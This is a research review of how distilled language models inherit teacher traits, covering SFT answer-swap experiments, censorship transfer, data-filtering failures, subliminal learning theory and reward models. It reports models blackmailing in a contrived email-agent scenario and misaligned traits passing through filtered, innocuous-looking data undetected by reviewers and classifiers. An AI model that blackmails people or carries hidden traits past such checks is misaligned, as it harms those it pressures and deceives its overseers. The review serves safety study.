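### Descent without the trait

Even if a test proves that M descends from B or learned from T, it doesn't show which of their traits M has. The evidence for descent can be unrelated to values, such as the order of hidden units, which doesn't affect what a model writes. That order survived 750 billion tokens of further training in Llemma, and that much training could change a model's opinions a great deal.

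Teacher tests have the same limitation. Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher after the student had seen only 32 of its answers, so a positive result doesn't imply that the student picked up much else from the teacher. Their main experiments also used mathematics problems, where a teacher's politics would rarely show.

In its accusation, Anthropic assumes that some traits pass on more easily than others. It warns that illicitly distilled models gain Claude's capabilities but are unlikely to keep its safeguards. If Anthropic is right, a test could correctly identify Claude as a model's teacher even if that model complies with requests Claude would refuse.

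## Does a student take on its teacher's values?

Anthropic's warning about missing safeguards is a guess about which traits a student keeps. Researchers can test such guesses by comparing students that differ only in their teacher. Experiments like this in 2026 found that students often pick up a teacher's traits, sometimes from answers on unrelated subjects, but how much they pick up varies greatly.

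### Same prompts, different teachers

In June 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a study of three traits in Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, the previous post in the same series, had traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and SFT, so the team looked for the source of each trait in the SFT data.

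Date confusion means doubting that the year is 2026. The team gave the model 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026 and counted the responses that expressed doubt. For blackmail, they adapted a scenario they call highly contrived, in which a model working as an email agent finds evidence of an affair and could use it as leverage. For negative emotion, they repeatedly told the model it was wrong, and a judge rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

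Olmo 3 showed none of these traits after SFT, but its SFT data differs from Gemini's in both prompts and answers, and either could explain the difference. To separate the two, the team drew 10,000 random prompts from the Olmo data and built four training sets. One kept the original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The other three used new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, with one model answering every prompt in each set. The team then trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

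The student showed date confusion and blackmail when it was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it was trained on the original Olmo answers. Both runs used the same base model and prompts, so the answers must have made the difference. The students of Kimi and GLM also moved in their teachers' direction. However, the students all showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

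Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity to blackmail, so its clean record is weak evidence of better values. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the Gemini student that learned from Olmo's answers. It noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other Gemini students, but it was the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

Negative emotion depended on the prompts instead. It fell when the team replaced Gemini's prompts with Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made no significant difference. Gemini's prompts may leave the model's reaction to criticism undefined, or they may draw out frustrated answers that Olmo's prompts never do. The team didn't investigate this further. The base model also seems to matter, since Gemini trained on Olmo data still showed more negative emotion than Olmo did.

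### Replacing answers and deleting them

The team next tried to find out which of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers passed on the two traits. They began by randomly mixing its answers with Olmo's in various proportions. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to take fewer Gemini answers to produce.

For date confusion, they then chose the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved role-play. They trained on four versions of the data for each trait.

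| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | present |
| deleted | Olmo's answers | still absent |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | absent |
| deleted | Gemini's answers | still present |

Swapping the teacher on 5.4% of the prompts was enough to remove blackmail, and swapping it on 7.3% was enough to remove date confusion. Deleting the same prompts did almost nothing. Swapping a random 7.3% of the answers would have reduced date confusion by only about 7.3% of the difference between the two teachers.

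The likely reason is that when examples are deleted, the student generalises from everything else it has learned. Removing the role-play prompts still left 9,460 answers from Gemini. Swapping the examples instead gives the student examples of a different behaviour.

The swap removes Gemini's role-play answers and adds Olmo's. Since removal alone had almost no effect, Olmo's answers must have suppressed the trait. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Gemini's role-play answers were the only source of blackmail. The first row of the table does show that they were enough to produce it when Olmo's models had answered everything else. Google DeepMind calls the chosen prompts "sufficient and necessary", but they are necessary only in the sense that another teacher's answers to them prevent the trait.

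The team also swapped answers on several other groups of prompts, and almost every swap changed the blackmail rate. When Olmo's models had answered the rest, using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, raised the rate. At least one of the two models had refused each of these 89 requests. Date confusion was more specific, and none of the other swaps affected it more than their size would suggest.

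Standard data attribution methods estimate what would happen if developers removed a few training examples. When many subsets can each produce a trait, removing any one of them changes little, so every example seems to have almost no effect. Google DeepMind's method can replace a large share of the answers while keeping the prompts the same, and each replacement affects the student more than a deletion would.

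The role-play result also affects what the blackmail score means. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to treat the scenario as a part to play, and that the student inherits this tendency. If so, the student learned to role-play rather than to prefer coercion, and those two traits might show up in quite different situations.

### A replication with public models

Arthur Conmy, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. He had various teachers answer 20,000 prompts sampled to match Olmo 3's SFT data, then trained students from other model families on the answers.

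The blackmail experiment used Gemma 4 31B as the teacher and Nemotron 3 Super as the student. Gemma blackmails almost every time in the version of the scenario used, where the agent's goal conflicts with the company's.

| Training data for Nemotron 3 Super | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| no further training | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all prompts | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, without 844 role-play prompts | 26.2% |
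| Gemma's answers, with Qwen3.5-9B answering those 844 | 8.7% |

The 25.8% combines three training runs with rates from 21% to 31%. Deletion again had no effect, while replacing 4.2% of the answers removed about four fifths of the increase. That still left the rate well above the 2% of Qwen3.5-9B, the replacement teacher.

The same Gemma answers had no such effect on two other students. Qwen3.5-9B-Base blackmailed at most 1% of the time after training. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 3%, but nearly half of its attempts ended in gibberish, so it was probably too weak for the test to reveal much. The Qwen result is harder to explain. Nemotron's earlier chat training might have made it better at using the email tool, but Nemotron and Qwen both used tools unreliably and both engaged with the scenario.

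Conmy couldn't replicate date confusion because he found no teacher that had it. Even Gemini 3 Flash showed none on his version of the test, which may have been too short or too easy.

Negative emotion did pass to Qwen3.5-9B-Base from Gemma 3 27B, one of the most negative models on this test. Conmy removed every example in which a judge detected any negative emotion, and the student still averaged 0.68 out of 10. Removing nearly twice as many examples lowered this only to 0.63, well above the score of a student that had learned from Llama. The student's outbursts were much milder than its teacher's. Google DeepMind had found that the teacher had little effect on this trait, perhaps because its teachers differed less from one another.

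### Denying facts about China

Conmy's most surprising result concerns political censorship. When asked about subjects such as Tiananmen Square or the Uyghurs, Qwen3.5-9B actively denies about 44% of the documented facts in a set of test questions. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B denies about 1%. Conmy trained this Llama model on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 general prompts, after a classifier had removed the only four examples related to China. The student then denied about 35% of the facts.

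He then added 660 prompts about China. The denial rate rose to 48% when Qwen answered them and fell to about 5% when the answers came from Gemma 3, which is far more honest on these subjects. As with blackmail, a small number of examples from a different teacher lowered the rate when filtering could not.

The "related to China" filter may have been too narrow. Later work by other researchers suggests that answers about politics in general might carry the trait. If so, the training data still contained answers that carried it, though the data would have passed any check for censorship of Chinese topics that a developer was likely to run.

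CTGT, which builds distilled models for regulated industries, found no transfer of values from teacher to student. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, CTGT trained a student for financial reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student described "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a public student of R1, also makes false statements on such subjects significantly less often than R1.

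These results can all be correct. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and the training data for a student that mostly learns to price options may contain fewer answers with a political leaning than general chat data would. R1's student started from a Llama model that already had its own patterns of answering. Whether a student inherits censorship probably depends on the base model and the prompts as much as on the teacher, so knowing that it was distilled from a Chinese model or trained only on finance isn't enough to tell.

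### Why does filtering fail?

Google DeepMind started with seven possible explanations for why a trait survives after its visible examples are removed. The teacher swaps help narrow these down for date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | How it fares |
|---|---|
| Faint examples escape the filter, and the student generalises from them | fits the results |
| The trait passes through data unrelated to it (subliminal learning) | weakened, because teacher and student started from different random weights |
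| The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what pretraining text associates with Gemini | weakened in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The answers suggest a kind of assistant that would also have the trait | fits, with mild support from the random mixtures |
| The prompts leave the tested situation undefined, so the base model's habits take over | weakened, because the trait came and went on the same prompts |
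| Certain prompts produce the trait whoever answers them | weakened for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, whatever the SFT data | contradicted, because Olmo's answers removed it |

The evidence against subliminal learning as the explanation is Anthropic's report that it occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. Conmy's students came from different model families than their teachers, which also counts against it.

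He also tested whether a student behaves like Gemma because it identifies as Gemma. He deleted every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names and trained the Qwen student again. It stopped identifying itself as Gemma but showed just as much negative emotion.

That leaves two main explanations. Suppose a teacher is slightly theatrical in thousands of answers. A student might learn theatricality directly from these faint examples, or it might learn the broader character of a dramatic assistant, including a tendency to blackmail when that fits the story. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict that training on more of the teacher's answers will strengthen the trait and that deleting the obvious examples won't remove it.

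Filtering can also fail because SFT never taught the behaviour. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours in a low-compute version of Olmo 3's SFT, including a liberal lean, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked about 25,000 training examples by their apparent influence on each behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. This rarely worked better than removing examples at random. With 10% of the examples removed, the model still validated feelings as often as before, even though only about 0.2% of the training examples contained validating wording.

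Their ranking methods could find harmful data. In a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones, a judge picked out 5,837 of the risky examples. Removing the 6,000 examples it ranked highest cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero. In the Olmo experiment, though, a model trained only on coding problems still leaned liberal and presented both sides. Rosser and Lee suspect that these habits belong to an assistant persona already present in the base model, and that almost any SFT data will bring it out.

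Refusal was the exception. Training on coding problems alone didn't increase it, deleting the relevant examples reduced it, and adding them to the coding data brought it back. Refusal is therefore more likely than a liberal lean to be traceable to a particular set of answers.

Even changing the answers didn't always change the model's behavior. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold formatting from all the training data, and the model used bold text as often as before. If they had looked only at the training data, they might have attributed the habit to whichever teacher used the most bold. However, their scaled-down version of SFT is a limitation. Only 49% of the resulting model's responses passed as usable answers from an assistant, compared with 98% for the released Olmo model, and a full training run might teach some habits that this one only brought out.

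### Leanings that pass through schoolwork

Liu and colleagues produced the preference gaps described earlier with much narrower data than general chat, where a teacher's preferences can show in many ways. Their pairs of opposed teachers, all versions of Llama 3.1 8B, answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets: WinoGrande, which asks which of two options fits a sentence; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For WinoGrande and MMLU, the student saw only the number or letter of the teacher's choice.

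The average gap was positive for every dataset, student model and pair of groups, but it was small. On questions about subjects the teachers had trained on, the two teachers' agreement scores were 62.8 percentage points apart on average. Their students' scores were 5.6 points apart for OLMo-2-1B, 3.6 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.5 for Qwen3-1.7B. For example, two teachers with scores of 0.80 and 0.17 might produce students with scores of about 0.52 and 0.48.

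The students may have picked up a bias towards certain option numbers as well as an opinion. The teachers had learned their opinions as numbered options, and some had also become biased towards certain numbers. On WinoGrande, where "1" is correct 51% of the time, one teacher chose it on 13% of questions and another on 95%. A student that copied this bias could appear to favour a group whose preferred survey answers tend to have high numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that the gap also appears with MMLU's lettered options and GSM8K's written solutions, so number-picking on WinoGrande can't be the whole explanation. But when they reversed the order of the survey options for their opinion-trained models, the apparent leaning usually reversed too. Repeating that test on the students would be useful.

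Teachers that looked equally opinionated also passed on their opinions to different degrees. Within each topic, teachers on the same side scored within 0.1 of each other across training methods. Yet those trained with SFT and then GRPO produced the largest gaps, and those trained with SFT and then DPO produced the smallest. Measuring a teacher's opinions therefore isn't enough to predict how strongly a student will absorb them.

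Wrong answers could also have passed on a teacher's values, since two teachers can be wrong in different ways. These teachers answered only 54% of WinoGrande questions and 41% of GSM8K questions correctly. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) largely ruled out this explanation by filtering out wrong answers. Tang and Yen trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that risk stood in the way of a business goal, and another to avoid it. Both versions then answered science and general reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and only the correct answers to them.

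The students still diverged, and by much more than in the opinion experiment. Correct answers to ordinary questions were enough to pass on most of the difference between the teachers. The harm-avoiding teacher chose the safe action in 56.3% of test scenarios and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%. The figures were 58.7% and 31.0% for their Qwen2.5-7B students, and 51.5% and 28.1% for their Granite 4.1 8B students, which belong to a different model family from the teachers.

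Tang and Yen couldn't reproduce this consistently. The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and Granite students barely differed. The students' willingness to comply with harmful requests also didn't consistently follow the teacher's. The teachers hadn't changed significantly on that measure, so a model that inherits one safety-related trait need not become more or less safe overall.

A teacher can also pass on a trait without writing any of the student's training text. In on-policy distillation, the teacher only gives scores. Granite students avoided harm 42.5% of the time when trained with the harm-avoiding teacher's scores and 33.4% with the other teacher's. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 35.8% and 28.4%. These gaps are about a third as large as those from written answers.

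### What "distilled from T" predicts

A simple way to compare these experiments is to divide the difference between the students by the difference between their teachers. Blackmail and the China questions had no pair of opposed teachers, so for those the trained student is compared with the untrained one.

| Trait | Student | Difference in teacher | Difference in student | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
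| Political and social opinions | three small models | 62.8 points | 1.5 to 5.6 points | 2% to 9% |
| Blackmail | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | about 100 points | at most 1 point | about 0% |
| Blackmail | Nemotron 3 Super | about 95 points | 21 points | 22% |
| Harm avoidance | Granite 4.1 8B | 31.4 points | 23.5 points | 75% |
| Denial of facts about China | Llama 3.2 3B | about 43 points | about 34 points | 79% |
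| Harm avoidance | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.4 points | 27.7 points | 88% |

The experiments differ in their data, students and tests, so comparing the percentages doesn't show which traits spread most easily. The percentages can also exceed 100%, since the Gemini students blackmailed more often than their teachers.

Suppose the teacher T in the running example scores 0.80 for agreement with Democrats, and the developers could have used another teacher that scores 0.20. At the rates Liu and colleagues found, the choice of teacher would change the student's score by 0.01 to 0.05. At the rates Tang and Yen found for their Qwen teachers, it would change the score by about 0.5. Because M learned from T, it is more likely to lean in T's direction, but we can infer little about how far. M's later reinforcement learning adds to that uncertainty.

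*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a teacher's hidden traits can become easier to recover as the number of teacher-written examples grows. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), answers in a teacher's own words produced stronger traits than the same content in the student's words. A lineage record could therefore include the number of teacher-written examples and whether the answers kept the teacher's wording.

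A record of which prompts T answered would be even more useful. If T wrote 95% of M's training answers and U wrote the role-play answers, M's behaviour in the blackmail scenario might resemble U's. Someone relying on a record that lists T as the main teacher would then trace that behaviour to the wrong model. Even with the breakdown, though, we couldn't rule out T as the source of traits outside its assigned subjects, because Qwen passed on its denials about China through answers about almost everything else.

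Conmy's experiment suggests that developers who know about a bad trait in T could keep the prompts that elicit it, or write several hundred more, and have a teacher without the trait answer them. This is more practical than filtering. The Olmo team discarded examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, but this may have left much of the underlying tendency in place.

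## Can a trait pass through data that shows no sign of it?

The students in those experiments learned from ordinary answers, where a teacher's habits could show faintly in the wording. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a teacher write only numbers, and a student trained on those numbers still picked up the teacher's trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nature published the full study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

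### Owls, numbers and misalignment

The researchers created the teacher by giving a model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it to love owls. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and kept only replies in a strict format, such as (285, 574, 384, …), so the data contained no words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these lists, without the system prompt. When they asked this student about its favourite animal, it named owls much more often than the original model did.

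As a control, they trained another student on numbers that the original model wrote without the owl prompt. This rules out the possibility that training on any list of numbers makes a model fond of owls. The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and with teachers that got their preference from fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) asked a Qwen model which animal it loved. It named a cat in 8% of its answers before training on a cat-loving teacher's numbers, and in 42% afterward.

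A more worrying version used a misaligned teacher, which gave harmful answers to many kinds of questions. Training a model on insecure code can produce this behaviour. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. In a more realistic test, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. A student trained on these solutions also became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

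To check whether their filters had missed signs of the trait, Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and had language models look for it. Neither method reliably found it. Changing the student gave better evidence that the filters hadn't missed anything. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student, which should have been able to pick up any ordinary hint about owls. Most other pairs of different base models also showed no reliable transfer. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

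The researchers acknowledge that a favourite animal is a very simple trait, according to Nature Asia, and that more complex ones need further study.

### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the base model matters. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small step towards the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs.

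The teacher starts from the shared weights and takes one small step, Δ, that strengthens its trait. Let L be a loss that falls as the trait gets stronger, ∇L the direction in which L rises fastest, and η a small positive number. Then

Δ = −η∇L

The student now trains on the teacher's outputs for some unrelated inputs. Let J be the matrix that shows how much each of those outputs changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. As Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out, one small step towards matching them changes the student's weights by

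s = εJᵀJΔ

where ε is another small positive number. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

Δ · s = ε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher. Δ points in the direction that lowers L, so as long as both steps are small, the student's step can't weaken the trait either.

The same thing happens in a model with only two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its trait score is a − 2b and its number output is a + b. The teacher takes a step that raises the trait score as steeply as possible, to a = 0.1 and b = −0.2. Its trait score is now 0.5 and its number output is −0.1. The student is trained only to output −0.1. Gradient descent splits that change equally between the weights, so both become −0.05, and the student's trait score rises to 0.05, a tenth of the teacher's, even though it never trained on the trait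 score.

Two variations on the example show the limits of the result. If the number output were 2a + b, the teacher's step would have left it at 0 and the student would have had nothing to learn. If the student's trait score were a + 2b, learning to output −0.1 would have lowered that score to −0.15. In a deep network, the current weights determine how each output responds to a change in them. A student that starts from different weights may therefore respond differently from the teacher, as in the second variation, and the theorem does not cover that case.

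### What the theorem leaves unexplained

The theorem covers only one training step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on small networks with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs unused for that task. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on random noise. It recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing would give about 10%.

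At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's update with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When they removed this agreement from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. Slight but persistent agreement was therefore enough to pass on the trait. Removing it requires knowing the trait in advance, so this isn't yet a practical defence.

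A student that shares its teacher's starting weights may still pick up little of the teacher's trait. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then had students with the same starting weights copy only the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion, while a small fully connected network passed on about 41% of it. The difference depended on how much the teacher's change showed up in its digit outputs, which corresponds to the size of JΔ in the relevant direction. Teachers that had moved very far from the starting weights also passed on less, because the theorem's approximation holds only near those weights.

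In the number experiments with language models, students see only the tokens the teacher picked, not its full probabilities. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, reports that the signal lies mostly in divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. These make up roughly 5% to 18% of the data. Paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the effect. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* reports that excluding the first divergence token in every example weakened transfer without stopping it. The trait score still rose from 1.1 with 10,000 examples to 7.1 with 60,000, compared with a rise from 2.0 to 8.5 when training included those tokens.

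The theorem also doesn't predict which traits will pass. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. They calculated this vector by averaging the difference the prompt made to the activations. Training on the numbers the teacher generated gave the student a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the acquired preference. Of the 16 animals, four had vectors with no effect on the original Qwen model, and its students failed to learn a preference for any of those four.

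This account is still contested. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found such a vector in students when the teacher had been steered with one, but not when the teacher had a system prompt. They used different models, which may explain the disagreement.

### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of these language model experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

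W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the addition. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million entries, but a rank-8 addition to it has only 65,536 trainable numbers. This restriction might force the student into a shortcut that full fine-tuning would avoid.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argues that the transfer comes from fine-tuning with LoRA. With 10,000 number sequences per student, transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks and faded at high ranks. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, where Blank and colleagues also found no transfer.

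Feng (2026) replied in July with *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, which used the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model and reproduced the peak when using Nief and colleagues' learning rate. Tuning the learning rate separately for each rank brought the effect back at low ranks. High ranks and full fine-tuning also passed on the trait, but they needed more data, in some cases up to a million examples. Adding new examples worked better than repeating old ones. At high ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800 distinct sequences.

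The June measurements hold up, but the general claim in the paper's title doesn't. LoRA makes the effect easier to produce with little data. A developer who fine-tunes all the weights on a large synthetic dataset can't assume the effect will be absent because a 10,000-example test didn't show it.

Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the effect depends on the prompt, and this doesn't rely on the rank argument. One student, trained with a system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default system prompt. A safety test that uses a different system prompt from the training run could easily miss an inherited trait. A test that only checks sampled answers could also miss one. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand steps while the model's sampled answers almost never mentioned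 cats.

Failed attempts are weak evidence for similar reasons. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. But Hadley and Gultepe, who used three times as much data and searched for settings that worked, found that their Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time.

### Must student and teacher share their starting weights?

Hadley and Gultepe argued in August that the link between loving owls and writing certain numbers is an accident of a model's weights, so a student can learn to love owls from those numbers only if its weights have the same accident. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transferred preference became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaningful associations, such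 as cats having nine lives.

This is good evidence that accidental links can carry a trait. But every teacher in the study had the same weights as its student, so the experiments didn't test what happens when the weights differ. Hadley and Gultepe inferred the need for a shared starting point from their explanation and earlier results.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the requirement directly in October. They used small base models, mostly with 160 million weights, from families whose developers had varied the starting weights, the order of the training data or the data itself. They trained thousands of students and measured the probability each gave the target animal, which can reveal changes too small to show in sampled answers. In the table, a run "beats every control" if its student gave the animal a higher probability than any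 student trained on neutral numbers did.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
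| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different start and training corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row has far more successful runs than chance would produce. For Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, chance would rarely put more than about 2% of runs above every control. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, data, size or architecture. But the gains between different models were usually small, and the medians leave out runs that failed to beat the controls. In Pythia, the largest gains often came after long training that also damaged the student's general command of language.

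The October results contradict the claim that a shared starting point is "required", but they agree with most of the earlier evidence. Cloud and colleagues compared far fewer runs and asked models for their favourite animal, so a gain of one or two points would probably have looked like noise. The theorem isn't affected, because it covers only models that share a starting point. Hadley and Gultepe assumed that training on similar data doesn't create the same links in different models, but perhaps it creates a few.

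Tang and colleagues found one possible source of such links. They replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference they usually acquire, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. A simple excess of certain numbers seems more likely than a subtle pattern across a whole sequence to influence another model, but Tang and colleagues didn't test whether such an excess explains transfer between models.

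With on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. This transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher's token probabilities cover animal names even when the student's text mentions no animals. In a related test that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. Judges and reward models can also pass on traits through their labels and scores.

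After the October study, a difference in model family no longer rules out subliminal learning as the cause of Google DeepMind's and Conmy's results. But subliminal learning between different models typically produces gains of one to three points, far below the rise in denials about China that Conmy measured, so faint traces in the ordinary answers remain the more likely cause.

### When the student acquires a different trait

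All of these studies looked mainly for the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured what else changed. For a teacher with trait z, they calculated how much training raised the probability of every possible answer z′:

SL(z, z′) = average of log(probability of z′ after training / probability of z′ before)

The average covers ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?". In one case, a teacher told to love emerald raised its student's score more for green than for emerald.

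Zhao and Zhong often found that some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. They ran 30 sets of experiments with 30 traits each, using colours, animals and cities, several open models, and data that included numbers, chemical symbols, maths solutions and Python code. Another answer gained more in 678 of the 900 cases. In 508 of those, at least one such answer came from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as another shade of green.

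With 30 possible answers, the teacher's trait would come first in one case in 30 by chance. It came first in about a quarter of cases, so the data clearly carry information about the specific trait. The score measures relative change, so a rise from 1% to 4% counts for twice as much as a rise from 20% to 40%. When Zhao and Zhong used the final probabilities instead, the overall finding held, although some individual rankings changed.

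Related traits gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 sets. This result fits poorly with Hadley and Gultepe's description of the teacher as a nearly random scrambler, in which prompts about lions and tigers needn't produce similar numbers. The particular numbers may be accidental, but the overall pattern may still reflect which traits the model represents as similar. Early in training, the students shifted towards a group of traits, and the specific trait became more distinct later. A short fine-tuning run may therefore pass on a vaguer version of the teacher's preference.

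A student can pick up the subject of a teacher's preference without picking up the teacher's attitude towards it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as the students of a cat-loving teacher. The teacher's attitude mattered more for owls and the colour crimson. Students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it.

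### Which sources to suspect

Suppose a teacher T has written 50,000 coding answers for training M when M's developers learn that T has a bad trait. To decide whether to keep the answers, the developers should check whether T and M's base model B come from the same checkpoint. Reading the code or getting a clean result from a classifier can't show that the answers are safe. If T and B share a checkpoint, the developers should assume that any answer could pass on the trait, whatever its subject. If T and B are unrelated, this particular risk is much smaller, though ordinary answers can still pass traits between model families in other ways.

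Teachers and students are related in some current pipelines, such as Nemotron 3 Ultra's, where specialist teachers start from the student. If one specialist learned to exploit flaws in its scoring, its harmless-looking solutions might pass the habit on to the finished model. Nobody has shown this in a pipeline of that size, but in the smaller experiments, written data had the strongest effects when the teacher and student shared a starting model.

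Public records may not be accurate enough to identify these pairs. Tang and colleagues found that some Pythia models published as having different starting weights shared the same ones, so they had to train replacements. Results also depend on the exact checkpoint. One Pythia checkpoint passed on preferences better than it acquired them, so a failed test with that model as the student wouldn't rule it out as a teacher.

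A record also needs to include the system prompt the teacher was given when it wrote its answers. In the owl experiment, the teacher and the untrained student had identical weights and differed only in their prompt. A file of the teacher's numbers, labelled with the model's name and hash, would give no reason for suspicion.

How much of a trait a teacher passes on can also depend on the teacher's own training data. In the on-policy experiments, Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that differed only in where they mentioned bears. The teachers had about the same preference for bears, but those whose documents mentioned bears at the start passed on much less of it than those whose documents mentioned them at the end.

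It would be safer for an investigator to test candidate teachers for a range of related traits, and for strong preferences in either direction, than to test only for the trait found in the student. Someone who found that M favoured green might test T only for green, get a normal result and wrongly clear it, when T's preference was for emerald.

Examining the student's weights may eventually work better than examining the data. Amjith and colleagues translated LoRA's changes to each student's weights into words and could identify the trait in nearly every case. The method needs the weights from before and after training, which developers usually have but outsiders often don't.

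## Where do a reward model's own values come from?

A teacher's answers are saved in a file that developers can search or edit, but a reward model gives the policy only scores. Those scores depend on both the preference labels the reward model learned from and the base model it was built on. In the running example, two pretrained models can therefore influence M: B, whose weights M inherited, and C, the base of the reward model R.

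### How reward training combines two base models

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the scores that grows as the policy moves away from S, the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began. For one prompt, let S(y) be the probability that S gives response y, R(y) the response's score, and P(y) its probability under some policy P that training might produce. Training looks for the P that maximises

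Σ P(y)·R(y) − β Σ P(y)·log(P(y)/S(y))

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when P and S are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

The paper that introduced DPO, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), gives the best possible policy for this objective:

M(y) = S(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

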